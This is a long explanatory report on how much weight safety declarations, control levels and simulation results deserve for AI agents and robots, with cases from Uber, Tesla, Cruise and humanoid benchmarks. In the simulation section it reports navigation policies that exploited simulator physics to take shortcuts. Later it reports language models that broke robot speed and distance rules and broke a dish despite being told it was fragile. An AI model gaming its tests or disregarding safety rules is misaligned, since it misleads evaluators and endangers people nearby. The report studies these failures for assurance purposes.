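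Whether a declaration can be tested depends on its wording. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what a checkable claim about a software agent must specify: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. In Zhao's main example, a firm states that a person approves every external email. The checkable version covers only external emails with attachments, sent in March, under version 3 of one policy. An auditor would compare records from the agent, the server that grants permissions and the mail gateway. One email that broke the policy would contradict the claim. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that the records captured every such email and that each one complied. If a necessary record is missing and no violation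 has been found, the claim is undecidable.

The Leeds company could rewrite its claim in the same way. It might state that from 1 to 31 March, under software version 4.2, the arm never moved faster than 250 millimetres per second while the floor scanner detected someone within a metre. The scanner and motor controller logs would show whether this was true, if somebody had kept them. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) calls an assurance claim without evidence "merely a promise". The new claim is much narrower than "works safely beside people", but it still has no support until somebody reads the logs.

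A maker's declaration is more credible when it limits a product's use than when it claims the product is safe. A maker that forbids using its robot arm near children loses some sales, so it has little reason to invent the restriction. An assessor can usually accept such a limit as stated and treat any use beyond it as unsupported. Stating that the arm is safe within its limits loses the maker no sales, so the assessor has less reason to believe it.

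### How far a declaration should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a robot is safe. Suppose also that makers declare 90% of safe robots to be safe, and 80% of unsafe ones. After reading the declaration, the assessor should put the chance at

P(safe | declared) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%.

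If 90 of 100 safe robots and 80 of 100 unsafe robots carry a declaration, a buyer who picks a declared robot at random has about a 53% chance of getting a safe one. This is only slightly better than the 50% chance of a buyer who ignores declarations and picks from all 200.

The declaration multiplies the odds that the robot is safe by the ratio of the two percentages, 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. A buyer would need about 25 independent declarations of this quality to go from 50% to 95% confidence that the robot is safe. Statements by one company in a brochure, a tender and a press release aren't independent, because whatever led it to make the first also led it to make the others. A single test that 90% of safe robots and 10% of unsafe ones pass would raise that confidence from 50% to 90%.

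A missing declaration is more informative than a declaration of safety. On the same figures, makers withhold the declaration for 10% of safe robots and 20% of unsafe ones, so a refusal should lower the assessor's estimate of the probability that the robot is safe from 50% to 33%. A declaration is therefore useful as an entry requirement, even though it is weak evidence of safety.

These percentages are illustrative, and the true ones would vary between industries. The result depends mostly on how often makers declare unsafe systems to be safe. If they do this almost as often as they declare safe systems to be safe, very little is lost under either version of the rule by giving a bare declaration no credit. The harder cases are declarations backed by something, such as a measurement, an outside check or the threat of a penalty.

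### The R-BED control ladder

*Risk-Based Evaluability Design* (R-BED; Srivastava, November 2026) is a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system in its deployed configuration. It includes four cumulative levels for controls, which are mechanisms outside the model's judgement that limit what a failure can do. These levels offer a way to grade the support for a statement about a safeguard.

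| Level | What the company has shown | Example: the Leeds emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| L0, present | The control exists and is on record | The stop button appears in the parts list |
| L1, designed | A review found that the control works outside the model's judgement, that the model has no way around it and that it fails safe | The wiring cuts motor power directly, and a broken wire also stops the arm |
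| L2, observed | Measured performance under stated challenge conditions meets thresholds fixed in advance | Engineers trigger the stop at full speed and load, and the stopping times stay within the limit |
| L3, verified | An independent party has verified the evidence of effectiveness | An outside laboratory checks the measurements |

A company's declaration that its robot arm has an emergency stop supports at most L0. Readers often take it as stronger evidence because they tend to assume that a listed safeguard works.

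At L2 the company must compare the threshold with a cautious estimate, not the raw result. If it allows the stop to fail at most one time in ten, 29 trials without a failure are just enough at 95% confidence, and 20 are too few. A measured control that misses its threshold stays at L1.

Srivastava grades the independence of whoever produced the evidence on a separate scale:

- I0 is self-assessment by the team that builds or operates the system.
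- I1 is assessment by a separate team in the same reporting line.
- I2 is assessment by an independent function within the organisation, with its own reporting line.
- I3 is assessment by an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome.

A control that only its own team has measured can reach L2 but no higher, because L3 requires an I2 or I3 party to verify the evidence. If the engineers who installed the Leeds stop ran a thousand careful trials, it would still be at L2. Srivastava adds that independence does not make evidence correct, so a poor test by an outside laboratory is no better than a good internal one.

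The Bayes example helps explain the cap. A team that wants its product to pass can choose easy conditions, stop testing after a good run or leave out a bad result, and each of these raises the share of unsafe systems that appear safe. An independent checker makes this harder to do. The external category is stricter than it looks, because a testing firm that hopes for repeat business from the maker may be too commercially dependent on the outcome to qualify.

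For claims where failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava requires at least L2 for any control that the safety argument relies on, and expects L3. Evidence from the building or operating team alone is not enough then. An injury from the Leeds arm could easily be severe or irreversible, so the company would need measurements and someone outside the team to examine the evidence.

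R-BED covers AI systems in general, not robots specifically. Its worked example is an invented software agent that issues refunds, and nobody has tested whether the method improves companies' decisions. Srivastava calls the ladder a proposal and warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. The ladder is most useful here for describing how much a company has shown, and it can be applied to real declarations from three disputes about road vehicles.

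### Safety self-assessments and the Tempe crash

In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, invited developers of automated vehicles to publish safety self-assessments. Its guidance listed twelve areas to cover, such as cybersecurity, validation methods and how the vehicle detects and responds to objects. Submission was voluntary and did not require the agency's approval.

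On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found that the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Throughout the trip, including 39 minutes on a public road, the operator's account was streaming a television show.

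Uber had rules that would have looked good in a self-assessment. It banned phone use at the wheel, required drug tests, and had cameras in its vehicles facing the operator. Investigators found that Uber tested for drugs only sporadically and rarely checked the recordings, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. They found no evidence that it had ever reviewed recordings of this operator. Uber also had no safety division or formal safety plan, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

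The attentive operator was therefore a safeguard only on paper, which puts it at L0 on Srivastava's ladder. Srivastava would credit human oversight only after someone had planted errors and measured how reliably people caught them at a realistic workload. Uber could have truthfully declared that a trained operator supervised every test drive, but nobody could have foreseen the Tempe crash from that declaration.

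Uber published its self-assessment in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. When the NTSB reported in 2019, 16 developers had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The self-assessments varied widely in detail and topics, which the NTSB blamed on voluntary submission, brief guidance and the lack of any assessment of the submissions. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* gives a later count of 23 submissions from 66 permit holders, and quotes Becic of the NTSB, who described some as detailed and technical and others as "marketing brochures".

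NHTSA intended the self-assessments to show the public that companies were considering safety, and to build trust. When more companies joined the list, NHTSA praised them for their openness. A self-assessment can serve these purposes well without giving an assessor any reason to raise a level. A reader who treats a place on the list as a sign that the agency has checked the contents is mistaken.

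Arizona's requirements show how little a formal statement may involve. Under an order from March 2018, companies testing vehicles with nobody inside had to state in writing that the vehicles met federal standards and could reach a safe condition after a failure. The state's transport department had no process to verify these statements. The requirement did not apply to companies testing with a person in the vehicle, so Uber filed no statement.

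The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them, including whether the developer adequately monitors its operators. The NTSB expected this to provide "a uniform, minimal level of assessment". An evaluator reading an honest report from Uber could have noticed the missing safety plan and asked how often anyone watched the recordings. But only monitoring in the vehicle could have revealed that an operator was watching television. Uber later installed a system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

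### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A product name can also serve as a declaration. The NTSB noted in its Tempe report that names such as Nissan's ProPilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot could add to public confusion about how automated a car was. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later addressed this issue in a case against Tesla.

The California DMV objected to Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to marketing text, used from May 2021, that described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars needed an attentive driver at all times. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the terms misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars for 30 days. In December 2025 the department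 adopted the findings but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

Tesla complied. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and on 17 February 2026 the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. Four days earlier, Tesla had gone to court to reverse the order and regain the right to use the names. It argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's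 regulators* (2026).

Tesla's defence thus relies on its warnings to correct what its product names imply. The warnings are more credible than the names because a company has little commercial reason to understate what its car can do. An assessor can easily resolve the conflict by taking the narrower statement as the claim, but this is harder for a driver, who sees the name on the car and can click past the warning.

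The department could reach its decision without measuring how often the cars crash, because the name implied something about who drives and Tesla's own instructions contradicted it. A claim that the system is safe with a supervising driver would have been much harder to refute, because that requires crash data, exposure data and a fair comparison. Changing the name did not affect this safety claim, since the cars had the same software and supporting evidence before and after February 2026. The dispute therefore lowered what Tesla claimed without changing the level it could support.

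Buyers who sued separately over Tesla's self-driving claims had less success. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not proceed as a class, because nothing proved that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. The ruling does not decide whether the statement was true, but it reduces what a company is likely to pay for a false one, since few people will sue alone over the price of a software option.

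### Cruise's crash reports

Tesla's product names were marketing, but Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, left information out of reports it was legally required to file.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. The vehicle braked, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It did not detect that someone was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged the person about 20 feet.

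NHTSA requires companies to report such crashes within one day and again on the tenth day, with a written account of what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the matter in September 2024, neither of Cruise's reports of 3 and 11 October mentioned that the vehicle had moved again after stopping. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November. It paid a $1.5 million civil penalty. It also reviewed its other reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

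Cruise gave NHTSA a full copy of the video on 3 October. It had tried to play the video in a meeting that morning, but the part showing the dragging did not play. According to Cruise's summary of a law firm's review, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials, and the company meant to let the "video speak for itself". OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported that the law firm did not conclude that Cruise had intentionally misled regulators, although Cruise employees stayed silent when the video froze.

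To resolve the criminal case, Cruise admitted in November 2024 to providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the report was inaccurate and incomplete because it omitted the dragging of a pedestrian.

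A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Zhao borrows from auditing the distinction between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the record includes every event. Cruise's first report could pass a check for occurrence, since the vehicle did brake, hit the pedestrian and stop. But it was incomplete, and a reader could discover this only from another source.

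The case also complicates the rule about deployed evidence. Cruise's reports described the deployed vehicle on a public street in its normal configuration, but they were still declarations because they were the operator's own account to NHTSA. If the Leeds company reports six months without an injury, an assessor learns only what the company chose to write down. The result counts as evidence from the deployed system only if the assessor can inspect the underlying records. Preferably, the assessor should also compare them with records the company does not control, such as those of hospital visits or the workers' own reports.

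### Declarations backed by penalties

Defenders of self-certification can reply that a declaration made under threat of punishment differs from a slogan. The United States relies on this idea for ordinary cars. A manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards and sells them without first getting government approval for each model. Countries that follow UN vehicle rules require that approval. NHTSA can then test cars sold in the United States, investigate defects and order recalls. The Cruise order lists other NHTSA powers, including inspecting companies, demanding answers to specific questions and imposing civil penalties that can increase with each day of a violation.

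There is a reasonable case for letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The manufacturer knows its design better than any inspector, and a regulator that doesn't have to approve every model can concentrate on those that cause trouble. New designs also reach the road sooner, which saves lives if they are safer than the old ones. A manufacturer that expects to be penalized for a false certificate has a reason to test before signing, so its signature is some evidence that test results exist.

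Bayes' rule can show how penalties change the weight a declaration deserves. If makers declare 90% of safe systems safe, and penalties reduce the share of unsafe systems they declare safe from 80% to 20%, a declaration raises a 50% estimate that a system is safe to 82% instead of 53%. Penalties may also make honest companies cautious, but if only 70% of safe systems then carried a declaration, the estimate would still reach 78%. On these assumptions, a declaration deserves substantial credit as evidence of safety.

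The Cruise case gives some support to this view. The omission came to light within about a month, and the company received two fines totalling $2 million. The other consequences were heavier. Cruise suspended its driverless operations nationwide, California's DMV revoked its licence to carry passengers without a driver, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*). But regulators already had these powers when Cruise wrote its first report, and the company still left out the most important fact.

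Self-certification also needs a standard to certify against. A crash test has a defined speed, barrier and pass mark, so a regulator can buy a car and repeat the test. The Volvo that Uber modified met every applicable federal standard even after Uber added an automated driving system and disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, because NHTSA had no safety standard for either system in 2019. A certificate for that vehicle could be true without showing whether the vehicle would stop for a pedestrian.

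Penalties are also limited because they deter lying but cannot alert makers to defects that nobody has found. Suppose that the makers of half of all unsafe systems honestly believe their systems are safe, and declare them safe at the same 90% rate as makers of safe systems. Even if penalties stop every maker who knows of a defect from making a declaration, 45% of unsafe systems will still carry one, and a declaration can raise a 50% estimate that a system is safe to at most 67%. Harsher fines can raise that limit only if they lead makers to look harder for defects, and the extra support then comes from the tests, which the maker could show to an assessor.

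Hidden defects are a particular problem for learned models. A maker of steel guards can usually calculate whether a guard will hold, but an equally honest maker of a neural network that detects people may know much less about when it will fail. The case for self-certification is therefore strongest for well-understood products with repeatable tests, and weaker for embodied AI.

### Where EU machinery law requires an outside body

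The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, makes a similar distinction. As adopted in June 2023, it replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027. It would cover a new arm of the same type sold to the Rotterdam warehouse after that date, but it does not govern sales in Leeds.

Under the Regulation, makers may assess most machinery themselves. The maker analyses the risks, checks the design against the Regulation's health and safety requirements, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The buyer sees only the declaration and the instructions, but the authorities can demand the file. The EU declaration is therefore stronger than a declaration without these requirements behind it, even where no outsider has looked at the machine.

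Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Part B includes certain saws and presses, and devices that detect people near a machine. Makers may assess these products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

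For products in Part A, the maker always needs a notified body. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, though the notified body then assesses only those systems. The recitals explain that data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity may greatly increase the probability and severity of harm.

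Whether the arm falls under Part A depends on what its learned part does. If a vision-language-action model chooses which carton to pick, and a conventional light barrier stops the arm when someone comes close, the model does not by itself bring the arm into Part A. A neural network that detects the worker and triggers the stop probably does. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a maker might argue that a detector whose training ended before the sale no longer evolves. On that reading, many learned safety functions would fall outside the requirement, although their makers would know no more about their hidden defects.

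To satisfy the outside assessment, a maker can have a notified body examine the design and a specimen, then declare that later units match the specimen. The notified body can instead approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, or verify a single machine. The first two routes do not require the notified body to visit the warehouse. Under either one, the Rotterdam operator would receive a machine whose type or quality system had passed an independent check, but would still have to find out how the machine behaves with that site's floor, lighting and staff.

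The Regulation covers some changes made after the sale. A person may modify a machine, physically or digitally, in a way that the maker did not foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. If the change requires significant new protective measures, that person takes on the maker's obligations and must have the affected machine assessed again. An operator who replaced the arm's person detector with a different learned model could therefore become responsible for signing the declaration.

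## Results obtained only in simulation

A company that wants to offer more than a declaration often starts with simulation. The Leeds company could run a million simulated picks over a weekend without damaging a carton or putting anyone near a moving arm. Unlike a declaration, simulated runs can produce evidence against the company's claim, and an outsider with the same software can repeat them. But they show only how a model of the arm behaves, so before using them to support a claim about the arm itself, an assessor has to know what the model leaves out and how well its results have matched those of real robots.

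### How a simulated test works

A robot simulator stores the state of an imaginary scene, including the position of every object, the angle of every joint, and assumed values for properties such as weight and friction. It uses this state to draw the picture that the robot's camera would take. The policy, the program that controls how the robot moves, receives the picture and outputs a movement. A physics engine then calculates the resulting forces over a small fraction of a second and updates the state. The cycle repeats until the robot finishes the task or runs out of time.

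Scoring is easy in simulation because the simulator records the exact position of every object. It is harder on a real robot, as Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETA*, which presents software that lets a general-purpose language model operate a robot. A physical robot directly reports only its own state, so testers often need extra sensors, checking software or a person to establish whether, for example, a carton reached a shelf.

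Testers can also restart a simulated scene from exactly the same position and run thousands of copies at once. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists other advantages, including that simulated robots do not wear out. The lack of wear helps a researcher compare two policies fairly, but it is a drawback for an assessor because the real arm will wear out.

### Where the simulator and the robot differ

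Contact is one of the hardest things to simulate. The force between a gripper and a carton depends on friction and on how much each surface gives way, and a small error in modelling either can change whether the simulated carton slips. Singh and colleagues also warn that an idealised gripper and a simulated clock that never varies can hide unsafe contact. Real commands sometimes arrive late, and if the Leeds arm is moving at one metre per second, the gripper travels ten centimetres further during an extra delay of a tenth of a second.

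Sensors also perform worse in reality. When Chen and colleagues moved their software from a simulator to a real arm, the depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, produced much less complete images than the simulated ones. Software that fills in missing depth helped, but the estimated positions were often still too poor for consistent grasping. Some sideways reaches also made the arm exceed its acceleration limit and stop automatically. Chen and colleagues suspect the tuning of the motor controller but have not confirmed this.

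Other differences come from things that nobody thought to model. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* collects several examples from robot companies. A walking robot from Fauna Robotics coped with almost every surface, but a very high-friction carpet tripped it up. Some older robots from Agility Robotics occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse picking robot in a simulation that assumed people would always walk to the nearest robot. Real people did not always do so, and this small mismatch greatly affected how well the company's algorithms performed.

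The Fetch example matters most for a claim about working beside people, because the simulator must then model the people accurately too. *Butter-Bench* (2025), which tests the practical intelligence of language models that control robots, cites simulations' failure to capture social interaction as one reason not to rely on them.

Simulation can understate a robot's performance as well as overstate it. A policy trained on real photographs may fail in a simulator because the images look artificial, but succeed on the real robot. An assessor therefore can't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score.

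### Ranking, success rates and unsafe events

People use simulated results to answer different questions, and a simulator may be good enough for one and useless for another:

- Ranking: does the policy that does better in simulation also do better on the robot?
- Success rate: if the policy succeeds in 92% of simulated runs, will it succeed in about 92% of real ones?
- Unsafe events: do dangerous contacts occur in the simulator in the same situations, and as often, as in reality?

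Researchers mostly measure the first. A common measure is the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ is its simulated success rate, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all the policies, then

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²].

The value of r is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It means little when the comparison covers few policies. With only two policies, r is always 1 or −1 unless they tie.

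Jain and colleagues also use the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how far apart the real success rates are when the simulator ranks policies in the wrong order. For each policy, they take the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy the simulator misranks against it. They then average these gaps over all the policies. Suppose policies A, B and C succeed 80%, 78% and 40% of the time on the real robot. If the simulator swaps only A and B, the gaps are 2, 2 and 0 points, and the average is 1.3. If it swaps only B and C, which could lead a company to buy a much worse robot, the gaps are 0, 38 and 38 points, and the average is about 25.

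Neither the correlation (r) nor the rank violation measures whether simulated success rates match real ones. Suppose three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in reality, and 75%, 85% and 95% of the time in simulation. The points lie on a straight line, so r is 1, and the order is the same, so the rank violation is zero. Yet the simulator overstates the weakest policy's success rate by 45 percentage points and the strongest's by 25. Jain and colleagues describe a simulator with a high correlation and low rank violation as well calibrated, but that description holds only for the order and relative spacing of the policies.

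These measures are even less informative about unsafe events, because the scores used to calculate them usually record only how far the robot got with its task.

### Paired tests on simulated and real robots

Researchers test how well a simulator predicts real performance by running the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and in the real world. In an early example, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on a wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a scanned copy of the same room. With the simulator settings used in a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. Under those settings, a robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts, but the real robot got stuck. After the researchers changed the settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

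The policies had improved at the simulator without improving equally at navigation. This can happen whenever a company trains and tests a robot in the same simulated world. *The role of simulation in scalable robotics* gives this as the reason Genesis AI, which makes a simulator, keeps simulated data out of the initial training of its robot models. If that data were included, an improved score could mean either a better model or one that fits the simulator's physics more closely.

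SIMPLER, the method behind the matched robot tasks described earlier, brought paired testing to robot arms. It adjusts the simulated physics to match the real robot and places real background photographs behind the simulated objects. Its results ranked several early vision-language-action models in the same order as real tests did. According to Jain and colleagues, however, its results do not correlate strongly with real performance for more recent models. Many of these models use a camera on the robot's wrist, and a pasted background cannot change with the camera's view. A simulator validated on one generation of models may therefore need new paired tests for the next.

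Jain and colleagues' PolaRiS system replaces the pasted photograph with a three-dimensional copy of the site. A user films the place for two to five minutes, and software reconstructs its appearance and shape in about half an hour of computing. Other software generates the objects from photographs. The user then places these and a scanned robot in the scene, and a conventional physics engine calculates the contacts. The company could copy its own two aisles in Leeds this way instead of relying on a warehouse someone else invented.

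PolaRiS scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with real success across several real scenes, and a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena, a large benchmark on real robots. These are strong results for ranking, but they are harder to use as assurance evidence because Jain and colleagues briefly trained the policies on a small set of simulated demonstrations. They did this to help the policies interpret the simulated images and to get a closer match with real results. The training did not cover the test scenes and did not have to cover the test tasks, but it still changed the model. Unless the Leeds company installs the retrained version, it has tested a slightly different model from the one in its deployed configuration.

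Some researchers replace the physics engine with a video world model, a learned model that generates the video a robot would see after each movement. It can start from a photograph, so the scene doesn't have to be built by hand. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the openly available models did not depict physical interactions reliably, and so gave poor estimates of how well a policy would perform. Using one learned model to test another is also awkward, because the errors of the model doing the testing are hard to predict.

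### Correcting a simulated success rate

The Leeds company cannot work out from a high correlation how often its arm will succeed. It could find out from real trials alone, but these are slow, and researchers commonly report a success rate from only 20 to 40 of them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method for adding many simulated runs to the real trials without assuming that the simulator is right. SureSim uses a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference.

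The company first runs some scenarios both on the real arm and in simulation. The average difference between the real and simulated results shows how far the simulator is off. It then runs many more scenarios in simulation only, and adds that difference to their average:

estimated real success = simulated success on the extra scenarios + (real success − simulated success on the paired scenarios).

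Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 92% of 1,000 scenarios run only in simulation. In 50 other scenarios, run both in simulation and on the real arm, it succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 70% on the real arm. Correcting for that gap gives an estimated real-world success rate of 92% + (70% − 90%) = 72%.

This is close to the 70% from the real trials alone, and almost as uncertain. The uncertainty has two parts. If the extra simulated results have variance V₁ and there are N of them, and the paired differences have variance V₂ and there are n of them, the variance of the estimate is

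V₁/N + V₂/n.

For the extra simulated runs, V₁/N is 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000, or about 0.00007. The second term, V₂/n, depends on which scenarios each arm failed. In the 50 paired scenarios, the simulated arm failed 5 times and the real arm 15 times. In the most favourable case, the real arm failed the same 5 scenarios as the simulated arm, plus 10 others. The difference is then −1 in ten scenarios and 0 in forty, so V₂ is 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.16, and V₂/n is 0.0032, more than 40 times the contribution of the extra simulated runs.

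In a less favourable case, the real and simulated arms' failures are almost unrelated. The real arm fails in 14 scenarios where the simulated one succeeds, and succeeds in 4 where the simulated one fails. The average difference is still −20 points, but V₂ doubles to 0.32.

| Evidence | Estimated success | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated runs alone | 92% | 90% to 94% |
| 50 real trials alone | 70% | 57% to 83% |
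| Both, with simulated failures a subset of the real ones | 72% | 61% to 83% |
| Both, with almost unrelated failures | 72% | 56% to 88% |

The simulated runs alone give the narrowest interval, but it is wrong by about 20 points. A narrow interval shows only that the company has measured the simulator's success rate precisely.

In the favourable case, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 64 real trials, so the 1,000 simulated runs add as much precision as about 14 more real trials. A million simulated runs would add the equivalent of only one or two more, because extra runs don't reduce V₂/n. To reduce it, the company has to run more paired trials or improve the simulator so that it fails when the real arm fails. In the unfavourable case, the company would do better to ignore the simulator, because the correction helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real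 results do. With these success rates, that requires a correlation above about 0.33 between the real and simulated outcomes of individual trials.

Badithela and colleagues found similar results on a real robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, modeled each one in 3D, and repeatedly drew samples of 60 paired tests. They scored each test from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (completed task), with partial credit in between.

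| Policy and test | Correlation between paired scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, tried on other objects | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| General-purpose model π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| The same π₀ model, three of those positions | About −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, up to 700 extra simulated tests reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 18.7 points to 16. For π₀ with four positions, the best methods stopped improving within the first 5,000 of up to 50,000 extra tests.

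The two π₀ results differ only because one of them leaves out the fourth starting position. That position was harder for the robot both in reality and in simulation, which was enough to produce a moderate correlation. Among the three easier positions, the simulator could not predict which attempts would fail. A company could therefore report a good correlation by mixing easy and hard cases, even if the simulator does not help predict failures within the narrow operating domain that the company's claim covers.

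The corrected figure is also an average over the scenarios the company sampled. If the engineers choose the 50 easiest scenarios for the paired trials, the correction will be too small. If heavy cartons are common in Leeds but rare in the sample, the estimate will not apply to Leeds. Badithela and colleagues had to treat their 120 objects as representative of the real world and draw the extra simulated objects from a separate library, because no large collection of real objects with matching models existed.

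Within those limits, the method quantifies the moderate version of the rule. How much the simulation results count depends on how closely they agree with results from the real arm, and they may count for nothing. But even a well-supported success rate of 72% is not evidence about injuries.

### The humanoid that succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes

Most published simulation results come without paired trials. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave nine language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 scored episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 came second by overall score, with 43 successes.

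The ten tasks included playing a toy piano, loading a dishwasher and watering plants. For each task, the model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Changing the scenes was a sound choice because a model could not succeed just by memorising positions from its practice runs.

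With 61 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 51% to 70%. That range accounts only for chance variation in which simulated scenes came up. The real robot's success rate could lie well outside it, because the range leaves out the error from using a simulator, which can't be estimated from these episodes.

The average also combines very different results across tasks. Astra succeeded every time at the toy piano, the abacus, fitting a part on a conveyor, and walking to a goal without disturbing packages. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes, and on the other six it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes, or 35%. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, so the average would be badly wrong for the operating profile of a household that wanted help with laundry. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success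 rate as low as 74%.

Some successes may depend on the simulated physics. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever the models succeeded in putting a box on a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms rather than closing the fingers around it. This might work well on a real humanoid, but it depends on the friction between palm and cardboard and on how hard the arms can press. Laurente-Ticong also reports that in a separate experiment, seven of the nine models, including Astra, broke a dish at least once, although the instructions said it was fragile.

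A second simulated benchmark from the same week, Robots' Last Exam, ranked the models differently. It required them to complete 16 whole jobs in settings such as cafés and warehouses. Kiến Thức reported in *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* that Fable 5.2 did best when the models controlled free-floating grippers, finishing five jobs, while Astra finished one. When the models had to control a complete simulated robot, with arms of limited reach, none of the nine finished any. The tasks differ from those on the humanoid benchmark, so the reversal does not show that either simulator is faulty. But a buyer relying on a single ranking would have chosen a different model depending on which benchmark they used.

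### Whether safe behaviour carries over

Artificial Analysis measured whether the robot completed its task. Researchers who ask whether a robot behaves safely often start with a written description of the situation, which requires even fewer resources than a simulator.

In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) designed a three-layer test for language models that direct a humanoid robot. The model receives safety rules, such as moving at no more than 30% of full speed when a person is within a metre and stopping when the person is within half a metre. In the text layer, the model receives typed commands and invented sensor readings. In the simulation layer, it receives a stream of virtual sensor data, and the actions it orders take time and sometimes fail. The physical layer uses a real Unitree G1. The commands given to the model and the scoring are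 the same in all three layers, so a difference between layers should come from the setting.

Only the text layer has full results so far. Four models each went through ten sessions of 100 commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules, while GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 full violations in a session. When the testers shortened the conversation history to reduce computation, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 3.8 to 7.2 violations per session. A preliminary run in simulation gave the same ranking and the same rise for GPT-4o-mini. The physical tests were still in progress when Bajrami and colleagues published, so their results show that the text and simulation tests agree, but not whether either matches the robot's behavior.

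These are all older models, but the limits of the text layer apply to newer ones too. A typed reading that a person is 40 centimetres away is always correct, so the test cannot show what happens if the camera misses the person. Bajrami and colleagues note that their robot's camera has no safety rating.

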